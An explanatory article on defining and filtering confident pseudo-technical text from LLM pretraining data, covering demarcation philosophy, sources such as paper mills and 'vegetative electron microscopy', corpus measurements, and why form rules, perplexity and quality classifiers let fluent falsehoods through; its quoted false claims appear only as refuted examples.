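# Filtering confident pseudo-technical text out of pretraining data, and what it does to model reasoning

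## What counts as confident pseudo-technical text

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The developer feeds it a very large body of text and adjusts its internal weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This expression has no term for truth, so a token in an incorrect proof counts as much as a token in a correct one. A developer who wants the model to learn more from the correct proof has to change the training data or correct the model in post-training, the later stages that teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason and behave as its developer wants.

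Pseudo-technical text is fluent writing that makes confident claims in a technical register, but its content is false, invalid or meaningless. Examples include a free-energy inventor's derivation and a supplement seller's page of made-up biochemistry. Most pretraining text comes from the web, which contains some writing of this kind. Developers already filter web text heavily before training on it. Testing whether their filters catch pseudo-technical text, and whether training on it makes a model reason worse, requires a definition precise enough to sort documents by.

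### From web crawl to training corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The pipelines that process it differ in detail, but *FLUX* (2026), which presents a new one, describes their core design as largely the same. *CuraWeb* (2026) gives document counts for the early steps. Its developers took Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and extracted the main text of each page, discarding headers, footers and advertisements. They kept the pages that a small classifier rated as English with a confidence above 0.5. They then removed duplicates by computing a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts, and keeping one copy per hash. This cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites reduced them to 39.1 billion. Deduplication and the blocklist together removed nearly four fifths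 of the documents, and no step up to that point assessed how well a page was written or whether it was accurate.

The developer then applies quality filters, which are rules or models that determine which documents enter the corpus. Simple rules remove pages that repeat themselves or contain little information. A model then scores the quality of each remaining document, and the developer uses the score to keep, drop or reweight the document. The model is often a classifier trained to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web text, a method called classifier-based quality filtering.

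Mixing is the last step. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes a main mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources, followed by two smaller stages. The first uses 100 billion tokens that combine the highest-quality pretraining data with maths, code and question-answering material. The second uses 50 or 100 billion tokens and adds long documents. The first of these smaller stages makes a filter's mistakes more harmful, because it may repeat a document that wrongly earned a top score.

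### Four properties, one defect

The definition has four parts, which can vary independently. Fluency means grammatical, connected sentences. Technical register means the vocabulary and conventions of a specialised field, such as equations, units, citations and numbered steps. Confident assertion means stating claims as settled, without hedges, error bars or attribution to someone else. Unsound content means that the claims are neither true nor well supported, the inferences do not follow, or the sentences have no definite meaning.

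A good thermodynamics textbook is fluent, technical and confident, so a filter that marked text down for any of these properties would remove the textbook along with the pseudo-technical text. The fault in pseudo-technical text is that its claims are nonsense. "The entropy of an isolated system never decreases" is a law of physics, and changing "decreases" to "increases" makes it nonsense without altering its grammar or tone.

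Corpus builders recognise the distinction between factual accuracy and quality of expression, but they seldom act on it. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo et al., 2026) lists the two as separate things a pipeline might assess and compares four well-known web corpora on both. In its comparison, C4 and DCLM do not address accuracy, while FineWeb and Nemotron-CC capture it in part. Its own rubric covers accuracy explicitly but combines it with expression and several other dimensions in a single score between 0 and 1, so a well-written false text can get the same score as a badly written true one.

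*Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models withstand fallacious arguments, gives the closest thing to a recipe for pseudo-technical text. Its "pseudo-facts" come from prompting a model to use precise, technical-sounding language, distort something true instead of inventing from nothing, and add fake figures, such as a 17.3% increase in an imaginary "Zurich Protocol" study. In one sample, the fact that water expands when it freezes becomes a claim that this expansion, "at the subatomic level", releases trace amounts of heat. Freezing water does release heat, about 334 joules per gram, but the heat comes from molecules binding into a crystal, not from the expansion. A checker who only looked up whether freezing releases heat would accept the sentence. This text was generated for a test, so it doesn't show how often people write such things on the web.

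An invalid inference can be harder to spot than a false statement, because the statements it rests on may all be true. *Responding to objections made by Sorin Coşofret concerning kinetic molecular theory* (Meléndez Schofield, 2024) examines an argument by Coşofreţ, who mails physicists newsletters attacking much of their field, that the standard theory of gases contradicts experience. At room temperature, the textbook formula gives typical speeds of 1,363 metres per second for helium atoms and 238 for xenon atoms. If one atom of each collides head-on at these speeds, the helium rebounds at 1,744 and the xenon slows to 143. Coşofreţ concludes that the theory predicts that helium heats up and xenon cools in a mixture, which nobody observes. His numbers are right, but he considered only head-on collisions. Some helium atoms catch xenon atoms from behind, which slows the helium to 820 and speeds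 the xenon up to 304, and temperature depends on the average over all collisions.

The refutation also contains an error. Head-on collisions make up a fraction (1,363 + 238) / (2 × 1,363), or 0.587, of the two kinds of collision together, and Meléndez Schofield reports that averaging with these weights returns both gases to their starting speeds. This is true for helium. For xenon, 0.587 × 143 + 0.413 × 304 is about 210, but the paper prints 238, which results only from swapping the weights. His conclusion still holds, since it is standard physics and the paper's simulation of 1,000 atoms also keeps the equilibrium speeds. The article is fluent, technical, confident and largely correct despite the wrong step, and plenty of good technical writing must be like that. Soundness therefore has to be a matter of degree. A text fits the definition when the claims its conclusion depends on are wrong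 and nothing else in the text supports the conclusion.

### Neighbouring kinds of text

Some related categories are easy to distinguish from confident pseudo-technical text. Misinformation is false content in any register, including non-technical claims such as a rumour about a polling station. Spam is written to sell something or to climb search rankings, and its claims may be true. Trivial social-media text makes too few claims to be badly wrong. A science-fiction author may describe a warp drive in engineering detail but does not assert that it works, and readers know the work is fiction.

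An honest error can still produce pseudo-technical text, because the definition doesn't depend on the author's sincerity. The swapped weights above are an honest error in an otherwise sound text. But if an equally sincere author bases a whole paper on such a mistake and states the result without reservation, the paper falls within the definition, since the author's sincerity doesn't help a model trained on it.

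Pseudoscience has more to do with conduct over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) describes three imaginary biochemists. One misreads a single experiment on a muscle protein. Another does sloppy work in many areas without pushing any unorthodox theory. A third runs one sloppy experiment after another and always reads them as support for the same rejected claim. Common usage reserves "pseudoscience" for the third, because only that biochemist's work has a deviant doctrine behind it. A filter usually has only one document to grade, which isn't enough to tell which biochemist wrote it, and the document's quality does not always match the label. The encyclopedia contrasts a creationist book that describes the structure of DNA correctly with an otherwise reliable chemistry book that gets it wrong. Neither passage counts as pseudoscience, but only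 the chemistry book's passage is defective as training data.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* describes a different category, speech without concern for the truth. His example is Fania Pascal, who told Ludwig Wittgenstein after a tonsil operation that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted and objected that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt reads this as a complaint that Pascal had offered a description without trying to get it right, rather than that she was mistaken or lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter picks or invents whatever suits the purpose. Bullshit therefore "need not be false". Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is objectionable because of its origin.

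Defining bullshit by the writer's attitude doesn't work for filtering, because a filter has only the text. If a bluffer happens to write a correct paragraph on enzyme kinetics, the paragraph is still correct and shows no trace of the attitude. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in a 2002 reply, summarised in the magazine *Prospect*, that bullshit should be defined by the product rather than the process. Frankfurt's account still helps describe what such text looks like and where it appears. A liar inserts one falsehood and has to fit it to the truths around it, while a bullshitter is free to fake the surroundings as well, so we would expect errors to cluster. Frankfurt also expects bullshit wherever people must speak about more than they know, which describes a good deal of commercial web writing.

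### Hard cases

Pseudo-technical text can combine correct algebra with a false premise, and checking the derivation line by line would not reveal the problem. One example is an argument that a wheel will turn forever if its hinged weights swing outward on the way down and fold inward on the way up. In the argument, n weights of mass m hang on each side, at distance R on the descending side and a smaller distance r on the ascending side. The descending side therefore pulls with a torque of nmgR, which is greater than the ascending side's nmgr, and the wheel keeps turning. The false premise is that both sides carry the same number of weights. A real wheel of this kind always has more weights on the ascending side, and the torques cancel over a full turn.

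Whether a retracted paper is unsound depends on why it was retracted. Journals retract papers for fabricated data and honest mistakes, which bear on soundness, but sometimes also for matters such as an authorship dispute, which don't affect the findings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fraudulent scientists tend to want results in line with established theory, since surprises invite scrutiny. A fabricated paper may therefore reach a true conclusion, but it is still unsound because it reports measurements that nobody took.

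A nineteenth-century textbook on the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light waves, is obsolete science if it carries its date. Much of its wave mathematics still holds, and physicists had good grounds for believing in the ether, though it does not exist. The same chapters would meet the definition of confident pseudo-technical text if an undated website presented them as current physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a parallel point about Newton's theory of gravity, which was excellent science in its century but is pseudoscience for anyone who now asserts it as more than a very useful approximation. The classification can therefore depend on a source cue, a feature from which a model can infer how far to trust a document, and text extraction may remove that cue.

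Judging text by scientific consensus can also reject a correct thesis, as it would have rejected Alfred Wegener's case for continental drift in 1915. Wegener was right that the continents had moved, and he had evidence in the matching fossils and rocks on either side of the Atlantic, but the forces he proposed were far too weak to move them. A judge who graded claim by claim would have passed the evidence, failed the mechanism and called the thesis open, which seems about right for that year. A rubric for web text needs a category for open claims. *PseudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI research agents resist pseudoscience, for example, excludes frontier hypotheses from the claims it counts as "not even wrong".

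A page that quotes a crank theory to refute it is sound, even though it contains the crank's sentences word for word, because its author reports the claim without asserting it. That attribution is easy to lose. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, builds test questions by taking Wikipedia articles on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories and having a model restate each misconception as if it were true, even where the article explains why it is false. A filter can do similar damage by accident. After scoring whole documents, Gan and colleagues score individual sentences, keep only those above a threshold, and join them together. Such a filter could in principle keep a smoothly written flat-Earth argument and cut the short sentence after it that says the argument is wrong.

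The last case is a correct proof by an unknown amateur, perhaps badly typeset, with home-made notation and no references. It is sound under the definition, regardless of its author or presentation, but most signals that a filter can check with little compute would count against it.

### Grading claims without defining science

Philosophers have tried for a century to draw a general line between science and pseudoscience, a task called the demarcation problem. Karl Popper gave the best-known answer, that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning some conceivable observation would contradict it. General relativity predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight, and observations during the 1919 eclipse could have shown that the prediction was wrong. Popper thought that no observation could contradict Freud's psychoanalysis.

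Falsifiability admits some pseudoscience and excludes some science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* points out that astrology is falsifiable and has consistently failed its tests, while string theory, which most people count as science, cannot yet be tested. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised a logical difficulty too, which is that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about instruments and background conditions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, postulated an unseen planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. Falsifiability gives no way to tell in advance which of these attempts to rescue a theory is legitimate.

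Scorzato (2016) pushes the objection further with an invented Professor Furbetto, who copies Einstein's theory of gravity but lets the gravitational constant vary with time, by an amount no instrument could detect before 31 December 2017. With a few extra assumptions, the theory also correctly predicts three lottery numbers. It agrees with every observation and makes risky predictions, yet no physicist would take it seriously. Scorzato argues that this is because a simpler theory covers the same facts by keeping the gravitational constant fixed and just stating the lottery result. Furbetto could make the whole theory look simple by compressing it into one symbol, so Scorzato counts length only in formulations whose basic quantities can be measured directly. No filter is going to compute the shortest such formulation for a web page, but a reader can still ask whether an author has added assumptions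 that explain nothing else.

Larry Laudan proposed giving up the search for a criterion that separates science from pseudoscience. In the 1982 trial over the teaching of creationism in Arkansas schools, the philosopher Michael Ruse had testified that creationism fails Popper's test. Laudan objected that most philosophers of science had by then rejected or seriously doubted the test. In a 1983 paper, he argued that no criterion gives necessary and sufficient conditions for being scientific, and that none could, because the activities people call science are too varied. Most philosophers who have since returned to the subject accept that there are no such conditions, but answer that a concept can be useful without sharp boundaries. Their lists of criteria have grown long, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one compilation of 70 criteria drawn from 21 earlier lists. Yet these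 philosophers agree almost completely that astrology, homeopathy and creationism are pseudoscience.

That agreement on cases makes a practical reply possible. A filter can check whether particular claims conflict with the most reliable knowledge now available, whether the evidence on the page supports them, and whether each step follows from the ones before, without deciding whether the document is science. Meléndez Schofield does the same with physics students, setting demarcation aside and checking one or two of Coşofreţ's claims in detail. This approach is easier to defend, and it also applies to text that no theory of pseudoscience covers, such as a faulty tutorial on database indexing.

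Grading claims requires expertise. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates concludes that only a physician can tell a physician from a quack, and a filter that grades claims faces the same problem. Grading also takes labour. The Internet Encyclopedia cites Brandolini's law, a programmer's rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes ten times the effort of producing it. It also cites the philosopher Kåre Letrud's suggestion to target a doctrine's core claims and leave the rest. In homeopathy, those are the claims that dilution strengthens a remedy and that water remembers what was once in it. A filter can save effort in the same way by finding the few claims on which a document's conclusion depends.

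Scoring the author's manner is much cheaper. In 1998 the mathematical physicist John Baez, in *The Crackpot Index*, offered a half-joking points system for "potentially revolutionary contributions to physics". Everyone starts with a credit of −5, and higher totals are worse. A selection:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Each statement widely agreed on to be false | 1 |
| Each clearly vacuous statement | 2 |
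| Each logically inconsistent statement | 3 |
| Each word in capital letters | 5 |
| Each mention of "Einstien" | 5 |
| Each new term without a proper definition | 10 |
| Comparing oneself to Galileo | 40 |
| A revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions | 50 |

The index does score content, most heavily in its final row, but one comparison to Galileo outweighs thirty-nine false statements. In *A Crackpot Index*, the logician Greg Restall (2003) noted with pleasure that outright inconsistency scores few points compared with nearly everything else. The index probably works well for physicists who receive such letters, because the people who write them often show these signs. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, offers some theoretical support for relying on such signs. He argues that theories can go wrong in countless ways, but that there are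 fewer ways to fake reliability and they look much alike from field to field.

Calmly written nonsense still scores low on Baez's index. The perpetual-motion wheel contains a false premise and a false conclusion, for a total of −3. Adding the five points Baez gives for a thought experiment that contradicts a real one brings it to 2, still less than the score for a single misspelt Einstein. The pseudo-facts that *Truth or Sophistry?* asks for would score about as low. An index of how people write can also easily become an index of their professional standing. Chris Caldwell, in *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, adapted Baez's list for a mailing list on prime numbers and added a five-point credit for every refereed publication in a closely related area of mathematics, which an amateur with a correct proof but no publications would not get.

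## Where such text comes from and how much of it is in web corpora

Amateurs post confident pseudo-technical text on unmoderated preprint sites, fraudsters sell it to academics who need publications, and companies use it to advertise remedies and devices. People now also generate it with language models, sometimes without realizing it is pseudo-technical. It is harder to establish how much ends up in a training corpus, because corpus builders routinely count tokens and duplicates but seldom count errors.

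### The main sources

viXra is a preprint site for authors whom the main preprint server in physics and mathematics turns away. It posts papers without reviewing them, so refutations of Einstein and short proofs of famous conjectures sit beside some competent work by people without an academic post. The papers are PDFs, whereas crawl-based corpora mostly take their text from HTML pages, so they would pick up little from viXra beyond titles and abstracts. A corpus that adds academic PDFs, as Olmo 3 does, could take in whole papers if its builders included the site.

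Predatory journals charge authors a fee and publish nearly anything, with little or no peer review. Their articles have abstracts, methods sections and reference lists, like articles in other journals. Paper mills write fake papers and sell authorship of them. Some mills get past plagiarism checks by running stolen text through paraphrasing software, which replaces established terms with odd synonyms, so that "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness". The volunteers who hunt for fake papers call these substitutions "tortured phrases". Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn research, cites analysts who estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of fake papers.

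That is a lot for science but very little for the web. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust, Romanski and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 23.6 billion documents drawn from Common Crawl. A million fake papers, each appearing once, would make up one document in 23,600. They could still dominate a narrow subject with few honest papers, and they would make up a larger share of a training stage that favours academic text. The size of a source is also a poor guide to its share of a corpus, because a crawl covers only some of the web. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who calls the idea that the archive contains the entire web "absolutely not true".

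Publishers usually leave retracted papers on the web with a notice attached, but copies in repositories or on authors' own pages may have no notice.

Sites that promote alternative medicine or free energy write for customers, and some of their text gets into corpora. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, sampled pages from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. One snippet reports that a Dr Hans Hertel found in 1987 that microwaves alter DNA in ways that "can lead to cancer". The photons in a microwave oven carry far too little energy to break the bonds in DNA. The snippet includes a named researcher, a date and a mechanism, and explains in brackets that DNA is the genetic material.

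Language models have made such writing much easier to produce, since their mistakes read as fluently as everything else they write. According to ZME Science, the word "delve" began to appear in a suspicious number of scientific papers in 2023 and 2024 and came to be seen as a sign of AI-generated text. Such a word shows at most that a model helped with the writing. Many authors use models to polish sound work, so the AI-written share of a corpus doesn't measure how much of it is unsound. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, expect the AI-written share of Common Crawl to rise and think it was probably small before 2023.

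Essential-Web extends past that date, with 12 of its 101 crawl snapshots coming from 2023 and 2024. Its labels include a "machine-generated" page type, but Hojel and colleagues' examples of it are placeholder Latin and garbled text, so a count of that label would probably leave out well-written chatbot articles.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is the name of a laboratory technique that does not exist. A Russian chemist who investigates scientific fraud noticed the phrase in a paper in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*, a Springer Nature journal, which later retracted the paper. In February 2025, Retraction Watch searched Google Scholar and found nearly two dozen articles that mention the technique or a "vegetative electron microscope". The senior author of one, from 2024, is an editor at the publisher Elsevier, which told Retraction Watch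 it was "content" with the wording.

There are two explanations for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". It may come from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" on the left is directly opposite "electron microscopy" on the right, and software that reads straight across the page joins them. It may instead be a mistake for "scanning electron microscopy", a very common technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Retraction Watch noted in a follow-up that most of the articles containing the phrase have authors from Iran. Alexander Magazinov, another fraud investigator, suggested to the site that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the 1959 article, and that an Iranian network of fraudsters had then copied the model's text from paper to paper.

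A model probably didn't introduce the phrase. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, places the translation mistake in papers from 2017 and 2019, and GPT-3, the first model known to produce the phrase, came out in 2020. The misplaced dot explains those early papers better, though a model may well have written some of the later ones. The scanning error and the typing error could easily have happened independently.

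Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, looked for "vegetative electron microscopy" in AI models and called it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. Witzenberger told the news site Freethink that GPT-3 produces the phrase but older models do not, which roughly dates its arrival. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports the team's conclusion that the phrase probably came from Common Crawl, which could also explain why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produces it. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training data. In a passage reprinted by Information for Practice, Snoswell and colleagues warn that deleting every page with the phrase would also delete the articles that expose it.

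Even if every article in the Google Scholar search had been in the training data, the phrase would have appeared in only about two dozen papers, plus the old scans and whatever copies the crawl collected. A model can evidently learn a meaningless technical term from very few sources. But learning a bad term is a much smaller fault than learning a bad argument. An author who mistranslated "scanning" may have used a real microscope and reported the results correctly, in which case the paper is sound apart from one word. The phrase is suspicious because paper mills reuse text, but a model's repeating it is not by itself evidence that the model reasons any worse.

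### Labels for whole corpora

To measure harmful content in general, Mendu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to label a million pages from each of three corpora. Their category of "ideological harm" includes health disinformation and "pseudoscientific indoctrination", but also political radicalisation. A page is "toxic" if it promotes the harm, "topical" if it discusses the subject neutrally, and otherwise safe. The toxic share for ideological harm was 0.2% in Common Crawl, 0.5% in C4 and 0.6% in FineWeb.

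The share is thus two to three times higher in the filtered corpora. Toxic sexual content fell from 2.2% in Common Crawl to 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb, which both use lists of banned words. The first share is probably higher partly because of what else the filters remove. C4 and FineWeb have proportionally fewer shopping pages than Common Crawl and more pages about news, health and society, where people argue about vaccines. Removing product listings raises the share of everything left, so the share of bad pages can rise even if their number falls.

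These percentages are only a rough guide to the amount of pseudo-technical text. They are too high in one respect, because the category includes a lot of political material with no technical content. But the prompt also missed many pages that belonged in the category. On a test set of 491 pages labelled by two experts, it caught only 57% of the toxic ideological pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were correct. If both rates held for FineWeb, its 0.6% would become about 0.8%. They may not hold, because such pages made up a tenth of the test set and are far rarer on the web. The prompt may also miss pseudo-technical text that sounds neutral. GPT-4o labelled the snippet about Hertel's microwaves "topical", the category for neutral discussion, presumably because it reports a finding in a calm tone and doesn't tell anyone to do anything.

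Essential-Web comes closer to the right measurement because a small model has graded every document in it for technical correctness. According to Essential AI's *Essential-Web* page, the lowest of the five grades, "technically flawed", covers documents with significant errors that undermine their validity. The top grade is for flawless technical content and formal proofs. A sixth label covers pages with no technical content or too little context to judge.

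Hojel and colleagues give counts for combinations of labels, which put only a weak limit on the share of flawed pages. About 116 million documents have mathematics as their first or second subject. Of these, 19.8 million pass a filter that requires mathematics as the main subject, a suitable type of page, at least basic reasoning and one of the top two grades for correctness. So at least 17% of the mathematical pages earned one of those two grades. The other 83% include good pages of the wrong type and pages that the model graded "mostly correct", and the flawed pages could be a large or tiny part of them. The labels are public, so anyone with enough storage could count the flawed pages in each subject. The count's accuracy would depend on the small model's grades, but it would cover billions of pages instead of a few thousand.

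### How often web pages contradict textbook answers

Experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest that, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered Common Crawl beats training on filtered versions of it. They accept that some data could still do harm, such as non-factual text that looks identical to high-quality text, a description that nearly defines pseudo-technical text. Their conclusion about filtering is therefore safer if Common Crawl contains little of it, and they made a small direct count to support their case.

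To check, they took questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam benchmark, and searched Common Crawl for pages containing the same keywords. They chose subjects with very rare keywords so that a match would be meaningful. GPT5-mini then judged whether each page supported the correct answer, refuted it, was related but did neither, or was unrelated. The table gives the average number of pages per question. The last column, calculated from the others, gives refuting pages as a share of all pages that either support or refute the answer.

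| Subject | Support | Refute | Related | Unrelated | Refuting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 | 0% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 | 6% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 | 6% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 | 8% |

In the three scientific subjects, supporting pages outnumber refuting ones by at least twelve to one. Mohri and colleagues conclude that actively harmful content is relatively infrequent. They also call their study "very brief" and acknowledge that models trained on the full pool may learn some inaccuracies in rare cases. For the facts they checked, the conclusion looks right, because a model trained on a dozen correct pages for every wrong one should easily learn the correct answer.

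This is weak evidence that pseudo-technical text is rare. The pages all date from before 2023, so they mostly predate the spread of chatbot text. MMLU also covers settled textbook facts, which cranks and supplement sellers often have no reason to dispute. A page might correctly name the gene behind a disorder and then recommend a vitamin that "switches it off". If the question is about the gene, that page counts as support.

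Many unsound arguments would also be labeled "related". In the three sciences, "related" pages are four to five times as numerous as pages that take a side. GPT5-mini compared each page with one question and its answer, and did not judge whether the rest of the page made sense. The text about the perpetual-motion wheel in the previous section would be "related" to a question about torque, or might even count as supporting the answer, because its torque formula is correct.

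Because the counts are so low, small errors by the judge also matter. If GPT5-mini had mistaken 1% of the other pages for refutations, that would add nearly 0.3 refuting pages per question, more than the count in any of the subjects, so the true number could be close to zero. The judge may also have missed refutations. If 5% of the "related" pages in astronomy contradicted the answer, the ratio of support to refutation would fall from about fourteen to one to about three to one.

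The averages also don't show how the bad pages are distributed. Across a hundred astronomy questions, an average of 0.14 means fourteen refuting pages. If each were on a different question, the two or so supporting pages there would outnumber it, but if seven were on each of two questions, they would outnumber the supporting pages by a wide margin.

A simple model in the paper's appendix shows how much this matters. It treats a large language model's answer as a vote among the training documents most similar to the question, with closer documents counting for more. If correct documents hold a share p of the vote, a perfect filter, which removes every incorrect document and no correct one, reduces the language model's error by −log p. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model's probabilities are from the right answer. With the average astronomy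 figures and equal weights, p is 2.03 / 2.17, or about 0.94, and the gain is only 0.07. On a topic where three pages in four are wrong, p is 0.25 and the gain is 1.39, about twenty times as large.

On some topics, almost every web page is wrong. Until fraud investigators exposed "vegetative electron microscopy", probably almost every page that used the phrase treated it as a real technique. The phrase doesn't appear in exams, so a search based on exam questions would not have found it. The same is probably true of particular free-energy motors and branded supplements, because sellers have a strong incentive to write about them and physicists and doctors seldom refute individual products.

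## Why ordinary quality filters let fluent nonsense through

When nearly every page about a bogus motor is wrong, the correct pages are too few to outweigh them in training, so the developer needs a filter that removes the wrong ones. But developers built the common filters to separate readable prose from the menus, keyword lists and machine-made clutter that make up much of a crawl. These filters also use only the text of a page. Ostendorff (2026) points out in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that pipelines use almost no information about the site a page comes from, apart from blocklists of domains.

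### Rules about form

The oldest filters still in use are simple rules about a page's form. Google made its C4 corpus from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), its rules were meant to remove text that is not natural English. They deleted lines that were very short or did not end in a punctuation mark. They also deleted whole pages that had too few sentences, used a word from a list of obscenities or contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". They deleted any page with a curly bracket because, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains, curly brackets are common in code and C4 was meant to hold only natural language.

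*Scaling Language Models* (2021) lists the rules DeepMind used to filter pages for its Gopher model. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, and the average word length must be 3 to 10 characters. At least 80% of the words must include a letter, and the page must use at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Other rules limit hash signs, ellipses and bullet points. Thirteen more thresholds limit repetition, including one that removes any page where more than 30% of the lines are duplicates.

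None of these numbers depends on whether the page is right. Replacing "decreases" with "increases" in the second law of thermodynamics swaps one nine-letter word for another, so the word count, the average word length and the number of stop words (very common words such as "the") stay the same. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a multilingual corpus, still requires two stop words per page, but describes such words as "not indicative of text quality" and uses their absence only to spot menus, gibberish and text in the wrong language. If anything, the 80% rule is more likely to remove a correct proof written mostly in symbols than a crank's argument in plain prose.

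Developers can test such rules by training small models with and without them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that C4's punctuation rule gave the largest single gain on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, but removed about 30% of all tokens. To find rules that removed less text, the FineWeb team computed more than 50 statistics, such as line length and repetition, on a better and a worse version of the same crawl. They picked 16 thresholds where the two versions differed and kept the three that helped benchmark scores most. One removes pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. This is a sensible way to find rules that improve benchmark scores, but it could not have produced a rule against false claims, because the statistics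 describe only the form of the text.

These old rules are still in use. *FLUX* (2026) applies Gopher's thresholds almost unchanged and adds a limit on unclosed brackets. Developers now treat the rules as a first pass. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports that the rules leave in grammatical but worthless text, such as gambling and advertising pages, and trains a classifier to remove it.

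### Perplexity against Wikipedia

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a page of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

so a page whose every token the model expected has a perplexity near 1. *CCNet* (2019), a pipeline for extracting text from Common Crawl, computed perplexity with a small model trained on Wikipedia and sorted pages into three equal groups. Journalism and other well-written text landed in the group with the lowest perplexity. Long keyword lists got high perplexity, but so did valid posts on specialist forums, because their vocabulary is unlike Wikipedia's. For this reason CCNet's developers deleted nothing on the basis of the score.

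A false statement barely changes a page's perplexity. Suppose one token in a 500-token page is wrong, and the model considers it a hundred times less likely than the right one. The average negative log-probability per token rises by log(100)/500, or about 0.009, which raises the perplexity by less than 1%. A single unusual surname could have the same effect. CCNet also used an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the few words before it, so it could not detect that a conclusion contradicts an earlier paragraph. In *propella-1*, which presents a set of models for labelling documents, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) write that "fluent nonsense scores well" under perplexity filters.

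DeepMind considered ranking pages by likelihood for Gopher's training data but decided against it, partly because repetitive text is very predictable even when it is poor. Crank writing is repetitive too, and once a page has defined a term like "zero-point torque", a modern model can predict each later use more easily.

### Classifiers trained on a trusted set

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) filtered GPT-3's web data by its resemblance to trusted text instead of its predictability. It trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to distinguish the trusted text from raw Common Crawl. The trusted text consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier used word counts to give each page a score s between 0 and 1, and the filter then randomly kept the page with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹. The chance of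 being kept was 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, under 3% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0.

Newer pipelines use different trusted sets. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) filtered the DCLM corpus with fastText, a very fast classifier that works from words and short phrases. The trusted set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

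What such a score measures follows from Bayes' rule. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of drawing page x from the trusted set and p_LQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the ordinary web. If the developer trains on equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier gives x the probability that it came from the trusted set:

s(x) = ½ p_HQ(x) / (½ p_HQ(x) + ½ p_LQ(x)) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)).

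Dividing top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives s = r / (1 + r), where r = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x) is the likelihood ratio. The slope of s with respect to r is 1 / (1 + r)², which is always positive, so sorting pages by score is the same as sorting them by r. Keeping the top 10% therefore means keeping the pages with r above some cut-off.

A kind of page therefore scores high if it is much more common in the trusted set than on the web, even if it is rare in both. For example, a kind that makes up one in 1,000 trusted documents and one in 100,000 web pages has a ratio of 100 and a score of 0.99. A kind that makes up one in 10 trusted documents and one in 20 web pages has a ratio of only 2 and a score of 0.67, although it is a hundred times more common in the trusted set than the first kind.

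Suppose two web pages are identical except that one contains the true sentence "heat flows from the hot body to the cold body" and the other contains the false sentence "heat flows from the cold body to the hot body". A logistic regression on word counts computes a page's score s from log(s / (1 − s)) = b + Σ wⱼcⱼ, where cⱼ is how often word j occurs, wⱼ is the learned weight for that word, and b is a constant. Both pages contain every word equally often, so their scores are exactly equal. The scores stay equal if the model also counts neighbouring word pairs, because the two sentences contain the same nine pairs.

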